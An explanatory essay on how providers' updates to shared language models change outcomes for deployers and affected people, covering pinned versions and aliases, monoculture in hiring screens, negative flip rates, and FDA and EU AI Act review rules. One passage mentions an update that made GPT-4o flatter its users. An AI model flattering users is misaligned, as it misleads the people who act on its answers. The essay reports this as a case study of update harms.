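# Reversing and Contesting AI Model Updates

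## How one update changes the rules for every user

An AI model update is a change that a company makes to a model its customers already use. Many organisations that rely on large language models (programs that take written input and produce written output) do not run the model themselves. They send each request over the internet to the company that does, through an application programming interface (API). An employer might rank job applications this way, or a clinic might sort messages from patients. When the company updates the model, the change affects all of these organisations, often without any action on their part. A job application processed on Tuesday may therefore get a different result than it would have on Monday.

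Reversing an update means returning the system to its earlier behaviour. Contesting an update means getting someone to review a decision, or the rule behind many decisions, and change it because it is wrong.

The provider is the company that makes and serves the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions, and the affected person is whoever the decision is about. A deployed policy is the way a system in use turns cases into outcomes, whether or not anyone chose it or wrote it down. For example, if a tenant-screening tool tends to mark down applicants with a gap in their employment history, that tendency is part of the policy they face. An update is any change by the provider that alters the deployed policy. One sentence added to the model's instructions can be enough, even without a new model.

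### Where a provider can make the change

A provider can intervene at several points between a request and its answer. These points differ in how quickly a change takes effect and in who can see it.

The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to its input. Replacing them is the most thorough change a provider can make, and also the easiest for a deployer to postpone. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights behind an existing model name unchanged and releasing new weights under a new name. A deployer who keeps the old name doesn't get the new weights until they switch or the old model is retired, while one who uses a name that the provider can redirect to a newer model gets them as soon as the provider redirects it. Although the release is public, nobody knows how it will affect a particular deployer's cases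 until someone runs those cases through both models.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Providers write one for their own products, and a change to it applies as soon as it ships. Outsiders can see the text only if the provider publishes it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Later, while investigating user complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

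Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests or answers and block or divert some of them. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, when a filter flags a biology request to the model Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the tool re-runs it on the older Opus 5. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and the session then stays on the older model. The user sees a notice in the main conversation. A filter can flag the first request, before the user has typed anything unusual, because that request also includes background material from the user's project. A provider can adjust a filter without changing the model, and someone using the model through an application may see only a refusal.

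Routing is the assignment of each request to a particular server or model. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the company spread requests across servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so the error affected some users much more than others. These users could see only a run of poor answers, and Anthropic at first found it hard to tell their reports apart from the usual variation in complaints.

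A default setting applies when a user hasn't chosen one. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which governs how long the model works before answering, from high to medium, and explained the change in a dialog inside the product. After users complained, Anthropic added start-up notices and a selector for switching back. Most users still stayed on medium, so the default worked as a rule for them even though they had been notified and could change it. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

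Retirement is the withdrawal of a model, after which requests for it fail or go to a different one. It is the slowest and most public kind of change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, compared the stated notice periods of several companies and found that they ranged from none to six months for generally available models. In the two cases where Facchini could check the promise against practice, the provider gave three months instead of six. OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows much shorter notice, such as two weeks, for preview models. Developers can look up a model's shutdown date automatically, and OpenAI advises them to run representative requests through both the old and new models before switching. These measures are for developers, and people affected indirectly, such as job applicants, have no reason to read a deprecation page.

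Software can also miss warnings about model changes. Claude Code prints a warning when the requested model is due to retire or now maps to a newer one. It omits the warning when another program has requested machine-readable output, so that program has to read a separate field to learn which model answered.

### Names that stay put and names that move

A deployer asks for a model by name, which can be a pinned version or an alias. A pinned version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, traditionally includes a date and is meant to keep returning the same model. An alias is a general name that the provider redirects to newer models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists redirects of the alias chat-latest on June 24, October 7 and November 24, 2026. In June, OpenAI described the alias's target as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but by October it described the target as the latest model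 available to paying subscribers. OpenAI recommends other, named models for production use.

Aliases and fixed model names are hard to tell apart by eye. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed model. An alias can also mean different models in different places. Anthropic lists "opus" in Claude Code as Opus 5.5 on its own API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's Foundry platform. An update can also replace a fixed name with an alias. For users connected directly to Anthropic's API, one release of Claude Code changed a saved choice of claude-fable-5 in their personal settings to "fable", which now leads to Fable 5.1, and showed "(auto-updated)" once in the start-up line.

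Pinning removes one source of change but leaves another. In a study of how long fairness audits stay true, Facchini coined the terms "version drift" and "product drift". In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it is served. For instance, on July 1, 2026, Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or withdraws the model behind a name. For example, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, as its changelog of October 8, 2026 records. A deployer who uses a moving alias accepts product drift in advance.

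Providers usually date product drift somewhere in their documentation, but mostly do not date version drift. According to Facchini, OpenAI warns in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that an unchanged model may then answer differently. Anthropic likewise excludes its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) from what it holds constant, and says that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. A pinned version is therefore worth having, but it is best read as a promise that the weights will stay the same, since the deployed policy can still change.

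### One update, followed downstream

Google's redirect can serve as the start of an example. The redirect is real, and everything after it is invented.

A software firm sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100 using gemini-3.7-flash, and an employer invites everyone who scores 70 or more. After the redirect, the firm's code sends the same request, still naming gemini-3.7-flash, but gemini-3.8-flash answers. Google announced the change in its changelog, but nothing in the model's response alerts the tool. If the new model gives slightly less weight to experience gained abroad, an applicant who would have scored 73 could score 68. The tool would leave her off the shortlist, the employer would notice nothing unusual, and she would get the usual rejection. The same shift would affect every other employer that uses the tool and every other tool that calls the model by that name.

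Nobody in this chain decided to change the hiring criteria. Google knows that the model changed but not that it was scoring this employer's CVs. The software firm could have found the changelog entry but couldn't have learned from it how the update would affect applicants with foreign experience. The employer knows whom it turned down but has no reason to suspect that the criteria changed, and the applicant knows only her own result.

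Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine the position of users who cannot say why the same input now gives a different output. The explanation may be missing because nobody logged the change, it may sit in technical documents that the user cannot reach in time, or it may arrive in a form the user cannot use. Recruiters who have learned over months which scores to trust are also relying on experience with a model that has since been replaced. In Ferrario and Hatherley's view, somebody has to choose which changes to bring to whose attention, and when. Announcing every change would flood users with trivial notices and leave them no better off, while freezing a system would make it gradually less suited to a changing world.

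### What updates contain

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a civil-society organisation, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. Updated models scored an average of 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

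The authors made their own risk classification by sorting updates into eight types and matching each type to the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Those sources include a model's reach, so releasing a phone app counts towards the total, as does a gain in dangerous capability. The 61.1% is the share of updates that could raise risk under this classification, and does not measure how many did any harm. Neither percentage gives a whole number out of 143, so the authors presumably counted individual changes within the changelogs.

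Changelogs also list only the changes providers chose to announce, so most of the version drift described above would never appear in one. The count covers announced changes up to January 2025, and providers have replaced their product lines several times since.

### From many officials to one system

Public agencies went through a comparable change long before language models. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it through two Dutch cases. The paper begins with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal with citizens directly and have considerable discretion over what each one gets. Officials handling student grants once estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw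 a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education.

The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each automated step required the one before it to follow a standard form, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, students entered their own data, software produced the decision, and a person looked at the file only if the student objected. The remaining staff designed and maintained systems, ran the organisation, or answered questions and complaints.

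Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each weigh the circumstances until 1990, when cameras and a central collection agency began imposing a fixed amount. A driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might previously have received a lower fine, but the law no longer allowed this.

The newer arrangement has several advantages. Software applies the same rules to an applicant whether or not they came by car, which an official might notice and hold against them. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was only partial and officials relied on it too heavily. Correction can also be quick. When Anthropic reversed its word limit after four days, the change reached every user of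 the product, whereas an agency with hundreds of officials would have had to tell each of them and rely on them to comply. Some fixes still take time to reach everyone. Anthropic deployed the fix for its 2025 routing error on September 4, but the rollout to Amazon's platform was not complete until September 18.

The same features also have drawbacks. In a human office, a new rule passes through many people, and some of them apply it late, soften it, or ask a superior whether it really means what it seems to. This is unfair to citizens who get a stricter official, but it also means that some officials will resist a bad rule before it has reached everybody, and that the people applying it can see its effects. An update to a shared model doesn't pass through people in this way, so the first sign of trouble may be a pattern across thousands of outcomes that no single person is in a position to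 see.

Bovens and Zouridis add two drawbacks. The first is that discretion moves to the designers, who must decide what vague terms mean when they turn a law into code. An administrative court rejected the way the designers of the student-grant software had interpreted the travel-expense rules. The second is what they call digital rigidity. A system that ignores circumstances can be arbitrary even if it favors no one. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, citizen panels to review outcomes, parliamentary supervision of the software, and publication of the decision trees.

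The comparison with language models is limited. The Dutch systems ran on if-then rules that an outsider could in principle read, whereas a language model has no decision tree to publish, so its policy can be seen only in its behavior. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so two identical applications may get different results even though the odds are the same for all users. I would argue that the larger difference for anyone trying to contest a decision is institutional.

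The designers of the grant software worked for a public agency, under a statute that parliament could amend, whereas a model provider is usually a private company with no duty to the applicant.

### Restoring a system and undoing its effects

The question of whether an update "can be reversed" is three questions, which often have different answers: whether the system can go back to how it was, whether anyone can undo what the updated system did in the meantime, and whether anyone outside the provider can make either happen.

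Restoring the system to its earlier state is mostly a technical matter. It is easy for a prompt or a default, as the Claude Code cases show, and harder for a retired model, though it may still be possible. Facchini notes that Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists, and OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Returning live traffic to an earlier version is called a rollback.

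A rollback doesn't undo the effects an update has already had. OpenAI could withdraw the April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, but not the answers they had already acted on. After the Claude Code problems, one of which probably made users run through their allowances faster, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, but this didn't fix the code people had written with a worse tool. In the hiring example, restoring the old model would help the next applicant, but the woman who scored 68 would stay rejected until somebody decided her case again. To do that, the employer would need to have kept the applications and know which ones the newer model had scored.

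The provider largely controls both steps. Users' complaints led Anthropic to restore the higher default, but the decision was Anthropic's. A deployer can keep a pinned version until the provider retires it, or change supplier. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes, but customers had a right to leave. The applicant is not a party to those contracts. Any claim she has would be against the employer, which did not make the change and may not know it happened.

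## Who gains and loses when many organisations share one model

The applicant in the hiring example lost her place on one shortlist when the update lowered her score from 73 to 68. How much the update harms her overall depends on whether the other employers she applies to use the same model. If they all do, each will give her the same lowered score, whereas employers with their own tools would assess her independently.

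Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term is an analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. When organisations use different algorithms, they form a polyculture.

### How rejections pile up

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. If the five decisions are independent, the chance of being rejected by all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so about ten people are rejected everywhere. If all five employers use the same screen, they reject the same 400 people.

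The employers send out 2,000 rejections in both cases, but sharing the screen concentrates the rejections and the successes on fewer people. About 78 applicants would pass all five independent screens, while 600 pass the shared one.

Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. Two employers can buy tools from rival vendors that both send their requests to the same language model. They can also use separate models trained on much the same data, which will tend to make some of the same mistakes.

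### A better tool that leads to worse hiring

Sharing can also harm the employers, even if the shared tool is more accurate than their previous tools. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this for a simple case in 2021, which *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises. Two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own tool, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's tool, or a more accurate public one. However accurate the private tools are, there is a more accurate public tool that each firm will choose whatever the other does. When both use it, their hires are worse on average than if both had kept their own tools.

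An invented example shows how this can happen. Three people apply, two of them good and one poor. A firm's own tool ranks the poor applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The shared tool never ranks the poor applicant first, but ranks them second 55% of the time and last 45%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring a good applicant.

| | The other firm uses its own tool | The other firm uses the shared tool |
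|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its own tool** | 74% | 70% |
| **This firm uses the shared tool** | 89% | 72.5% |

Switching to the shared tool raises a firm's own chance of a good hire, whatever the other firm does. So both firms switch, and each ends up with a 72.5% chance, slightly below the 74% it started with. The shared tool's first choice is always good, but the firm that hires second has to take the next applicant on the same list, who is more often than not the poor one. With separate tools, the second firm would have chosen from its own ranking.

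The loss in this example is small, and Hedden and Raghavan stress that the loss in the 2021 model is also modest and arises only under particular conditions. They also draw on later work by Kleinberg and others to show how large the loss can be. If firms can choose between shared and independent tools, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one they reach by each pursuing their own interest.

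### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people get the same result everywhere, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions.

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything below 0.5 as "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. Because positions drew about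 2,400 applications each, the researchers treated not being recommended as equivalent to rejection, although they could not see whom the employers hired.

Some people will fail every screen by bad luck, so a count of those people doesn't show by itself that the screens are connected. Four of the researchers had argued in a 2022 paper that monoculture could produce outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people receive the same result from every organisation they approach. To measure it, the 2026 study compares two numbers. The observed rate is the share of applicants who failed at every position they applied for. The baseline is the share who would have failed everywhere if the decisions had been independent. For someone who applied to k positions, it is

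(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ),

where each s is the share of applicants that the position's model recommends. If three positions reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants, for instance, the baseline is 6%. The researchers calculate this for each applicant's own set of positions and take the average. Any excess of the observed rate over the baseline means that the outcomes move together.

The study found that, for every number of applications, more people failed everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten. As a rough guide, if every position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, independent decisions would have given about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The 4% figure is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom failed at all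 ten positions. The figure for four applications is firmer because it is based on 35,712 people. Most people in the data (84%) applied only once, so the study can't show what happened to them elsewhere.

Employers rarely shared an entire model. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, and of roughly 12,000 possible pairs of employers, 142 had at least one model in common. They may have missed some shared models, because pymetrics could have given the same model two different labels. Very few applicants met the same model at two employers, so the excess comes mostly from models that differ but draw on the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so a person who played badly in January carried the same results to every application until December. The study also counts positions rather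 than employers, so some of the people who failed everywhere may have applied for several jobs at one company.

The 40% in the five-employer example is thus a limiting case that these data do not come close to. Tools built on language models might come closer, because a provider serves the same weights to every customer, whereas pymetrics trained a new model for each client. But each customer also adds its own instructions and cut-off. The study has no data on such tools.

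### What the excess can and cannot prove

The same researchers checked their baseline against an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of failing everywhere in that experiment closely matched the baseline. The researchers take this to suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

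The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs they apply for. A strong candidate will pass many screens and a weak one will fail many, even if the screeners work independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Their result shows that the outcomes were connected, but not how much of the connection came from shared mistakes.

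A shared vendor also doesn't always mean that more people fail everywhere. Of the fictitious applicants with four applications, 29% got no callbacks, while 10% of applicants failed all four pymetrics screens. The two percentages measure different things, because a callback comes at a later stage than a recommendation, and the companies in the experiment called back only about a quarter of applicants. Still, they show that low acceptance rates can shut out more people than correlation does.

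To find out whether applying elsewhere could have helped the unlucky applicants, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of people through its other models. They got usable results for 939 people and 495 models, and everyone passed at least 52 of the models. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

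The study also found losses that fell on particular groups. US regulators may investigate a selection procedure if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, well within that limit. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The company had tried to remove bias from each model. A vendor that reports one average for all its customers can therefore hide a disparity that applicants to a particular job face.

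### The argument that sharing does little harm

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the danger of exclusion. Their main reply is that a screening tool doesn't determine the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate will go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate's risk is one in three either way. Even when the firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by one can still be hired by the next, because the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the second.

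On this view, the contrast between 1% and 40% depends on letting every employer accept everyone who reaches a fixed mark. About 990 of the 1,000 people then get at least one acceptance with separate tools, compared with 600 with a shared screen. For hiring, this amounts to assuming that more jobs are available when employers use separate tools.

The reply is sound as far as jobs go, but it doesn't refute the hiring study, which counted an applicant as passing if they scored at least 0.5, however many others did too. The number of people who never reach a recruiter can therefore rise or fall while the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan answer that getting past a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job, apart from some interview practice or encouragement. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the hiring study, holds that a person has had a chance only if a human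 considers their application. One practical reason to favour her view is that a recruiter who reads the application might notice that the score makes no sense, which matters to someone hoping to contest a decision. An applicant who fails every automated screen never reaches anyone who could notice.

The reply about jobs is also weaker where nothing limits how many people can pass or fail. Any number of customers can trip a bank's fraud filter, and any number of patients can receive a low priority from a program that sorts their messages. One person's bad result doesn't improve anyone else's in these cases, so the arithmetic of the five employers applies directly. Hedden and Raghavan accept this for film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, though they expect juries to want to differ from one another. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

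Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether sharing a model would shut out the same people for years. A strict monoculture might score people once and pass the result to every employer, leaving them no way to improve. Hedden and Raghavan regard this as a caricature, since a reasonable algorithm would take account of things people can change, such as their education. Yet pymetrics came fairly close to it for 330 days at a time. An update changes everyone's ranking at once, so it could let in some of the people who were shut out, but it would shut out others instead. The change might have nothing to do with what any of them had done.

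Sharing also has advantages. In one model that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, firms with a common ranking make offers to the same people, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their first-choice firm. Discrimination may also be easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces every outcome. The hiring study supports this, since one vendor's records let the researchers examine positions at 156 employers and re-run the decisions. But they could do so only because pymetrics agreed to give them the data.

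The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. Suppose a platform ranks candidates by how well similar people have done, and a good candidate's first few results are poor. The platform stops recommending them, so it gets no further results that could correct the mistake. Platforms with separate records are less likely to all make the same mistake. In simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms produced better hires over time than one shared algorithm of similar quality. A shared algorithm that pooled the information of all the separate ones did better still, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build it cheaply, since it might require collecting every hiring manager's opinion.

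They expect competition to limit the damage in any case, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom the common tool has missed. But the firm must first know that its tool is missing them, and an employer that doesn't know its supplier's model has changed has no particular reason to check.

### Right answers that an update makes wrong

Even an update that improves a model makes some of its decisions worse. A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

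NFR = Pr(new wrong | old right).

Suppose a system decides 1,000,000 cases, and an update raises its accuracy from 90% to 92%, or from 900,000 correct decisions to 920,000. If the flip rate is 3%, the update makes 27,000 previously correct decisions wrong, so it must also correct 47,000 wrong ones to produce the net gain of 20,000. A provider would report a gain of two percentage points, but 47,000 people have gained from the update and 27,000 have lost.

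Working out how many people are in each group requires comparing the two versions case by case, because the accuracy figures alone are not enough. The new version's 80,000 mistakes could all be cases that the old version also got wrong, which would mean no negative flips, or they could all be new, which would mean a flip rate of almost 9%.

Some researchers count flips as a share of all cases instead. By that definition, a rate of 3% in the example would mean 30,000 flips, so readers need to know which definition each published rate uses before comparing them. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *MUSCLE*. They trained Meta's language models Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the same multiple-choice task, picking a sensible continuation of a passage. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%, even though 10.27% of all cases went from right to wrong.

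Echterhoff and colleagues then tried to prevent the flips. They added a small set of extra weights to the new model and trained it further. Where it predicted the wrong word, they pulled it towards the old version's prediction, and where it predicted the right one, they kept it close to the new version. This cut the flips between the two Llama models by about 40% and raised accuracy. The method helped much less when the new version was far better than the old one, and in one such case it lowered accuracy on school mathematics by three points. A deployer who reaches a model only through an API usually can't train it this way, so the method is mainly useful to the provider or to someone who runs the model themselves.

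Newer models still produce negative flips. Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of several openly available models on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The table gives some of their results.

| Test | Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 | 2.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +12.7 | 132 of 559 | 23.6% |
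| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +1.2 | 15 of 125 | 12.0% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 | 29.1% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 | 24.7% |

A large gain in accuracy did not guarantee a low flip rate. Gemma's score on the multiple-choice test rose by 14 points, but the new version wrongly answered a quarter of the questions the old one had got right. Some of those losses are probably less serious than they sound, because the old model got fewer than a third of the questions right, and some of its correct answers will have been lucky guesses that a new version need not repeat.

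These models are small by current standards, with seven to nine billion weights each, and none used a separate reasoning phase before answering. Their rates aren't reliable estimates for the much larger commercial models that most deployers use. A deployer's rate depends on its own cases, and the deployer can measure that rate only if it has cases with known correct answers and access to both model versions.

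### Trying to spot the flips in advance

If a deployer could tell which decisions an update was likely to spoil, it could send those to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. The simplest is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much lower the probability of the new model's answer is under the old model.

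Sheng and Lu scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that had stayed correct. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions more often added useful information. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide for programs because a program can look fluent and still fail when run. No sign worked best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

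The good scores also came from tests restricted to cases that the old model had got right, and a deployer seldom knows which cases those are in live use. When Sheng and Lu removed this restriction, the score for confidence on the multiple-choice test fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Some, but not all, of the comparisons between versions held up better.

Sheng and Lu also tried a remedy, sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. For one update of Qwen, choosing cases by confidence caught 40% of the flips in school mathematics, while comparing versions caught 27%. For an update of Gemma, confidence caught none of the flips in programming, while comparing versions caught 29%. Returning a case to the old model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Of the three examples that used a comparison between versions, only the Gemma one clearly raised overall accuracy, by 1.8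 points. That result comes from 17 flips, and they chose the warning sign after seeing which one had worked.

Most organisations that depend on a commercial model couldn't apply even this much. The tests needed access to the models' internal workings and detailed probabilities, which providers of closed models don't expose. The remedy also requires the old version to still be running, and a provider may have retired it. For now, checking a sample of real cases on both versions is a more dependable way to predict an update's effects than trying to identify the individual losers.

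### When a flip reaches every employer

Negative flips do more damage to an individual when organisations share a model. Suppose five employers would all correctly accept the same 900,000 applicants, and each employer's model then receives an update with a 3% flip rate. The employers will make 135,000 new wrongful rejections in total, whether or not they share a model.

If the five models are separate and their flips are independent, about 127,000 people lose at least one acceptance, nearly all lose only one or two, and almost certainly nobody loses all five. If the employers share one model, 27,000 people lose all five and the other 873,000 lose nothing. Sharing therefore harms fewer people but harms each of them much more. In practice, separate models would fall between these two cases, since they share some errors.

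The benefits of an update concentrate in the same way. All five employers could now accept someone whom the old shared model had wrongly rejected everywhere, and a single repair to a shared model would correct future decisions at every employer. But an applicant who has lost all five acceptances would have to make five separate appeals about the same fault, to employers who may each believe that their own system is working normally, while an applicant who has lost only one may not need to appeal.

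## Deciding before release which updates need notice and review

A check before the update went live might have spared that applicant all five appeals. Providers release too many updates to give each one a full review, so someone needs a rule, called a trigger, to decide which updates can go out directly, which require notice to the people who rely on the system, and which must wait for a review.

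### From a change to a decision

The procedure is to describe the change, measure its effect on outcomes, compare that effect with a threshold fixed in advance, and then release the update, notify people or send the update for review. A provider can do this before release, and a deployer with a pinned version can do it before switching to the new one. A deployer that uses an alias can't, because the new model is already answering requests by the time the deployer can test it.

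The description of an update should cover what changed, why, and whose cases it could affect. A reviewer can test a specific description like "We retrained the model on last year's applications", but not a vague one like "quality improvements". The tester should run the same cases through both versions and compare the results one by one, since overall rates can hide cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The team has to set the threshold for notice and review before it sees the results, because after months of work on an update it will be tempted to find any result acceptable.

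Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, demonstrated most of this procedure on a harmful update. They trained a copy of a small Qwen2.5 language model on bad medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from seeking care. They then gave the original and the copy 93 requests describing urgent medical situations, and used a list of key phrases to count the answers that recommended immediate help. The count fell from 27 (29.0%) for the original to 10 (10.8%) for the copy, which exceeded their threshold of a ten-percentage-point change.

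They also trained a copy on correct medical advice to check that retraining itself hadn't caused the fall. That copy's rate was 36.6%, a rise small enough to be due to chance. A developer who saw both results would know to replace the training data and could keep the rest of the process.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 8.6 to 29.0 points. The 93 cases were enough to show that the rate had fallen, but not quite enough to show that it had fallen by more than ten points. Anyone who writes a threshold should state whether the best estimate or the whole interval has to cross it, because the two can give different answers in a small test.

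### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them, and a significant change to a device can require another application. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for a set of future changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans.

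A plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make; a modification protocol for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA divided the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and asked manufacturers to link each planned change to the methods that apply to it.

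The planned changes must be specific and stay within the device's intended use. According to a lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer might plan to improve the device's measurements, accept more kinds of input, or raise performance for a defined group of patients. It should state how often it will release updates, whether they will be automatic, and whether they will go to all devices or only some. The manufacturer can then release a planned change without a new application if it follows the protocol and the updated device meets the plan's acceptance criteria. If the change isn't in the plan or fails the criteria, the manufacturer has to apply again.

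The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. But the plans are in use. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the FDA has authorised them through all three of its main routes to market.

Their main advantage is that someone outside the company examines the tests and the pass mark before there are any results to argue about. This works because a device has a narrow purpose, so its manufacturer can list the changes it expects to make. The provider of a general-purpose model can't do the same for every hiring tool and clinic that depends on the model. A deployer with one narrow task could still use the method by writing down which model updates it will accept and which tests each must pass first.

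### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, including systems that help decide who gets a job and many that are built into medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, human oversight and data quality. The provider is whoever is responsible for the system, which may be a different company from the one that made the model inside it.

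Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the same article exempts changes that the provider predetermined and documented at the initial assessment. This resembles an FDA predetermined change control plan, because a provider can avoid a later review by specifying the change in advance.

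These duties do not apply yet. The original deadline for systems in listed areas such as employment was August 2, 2026, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, moved it to December 2, 2027. For systems covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2, 2028, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

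Applying the definition can be difficult even in a simple case. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, uses the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one and accuracy changes significantly. The last case depends largely on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a replacement.

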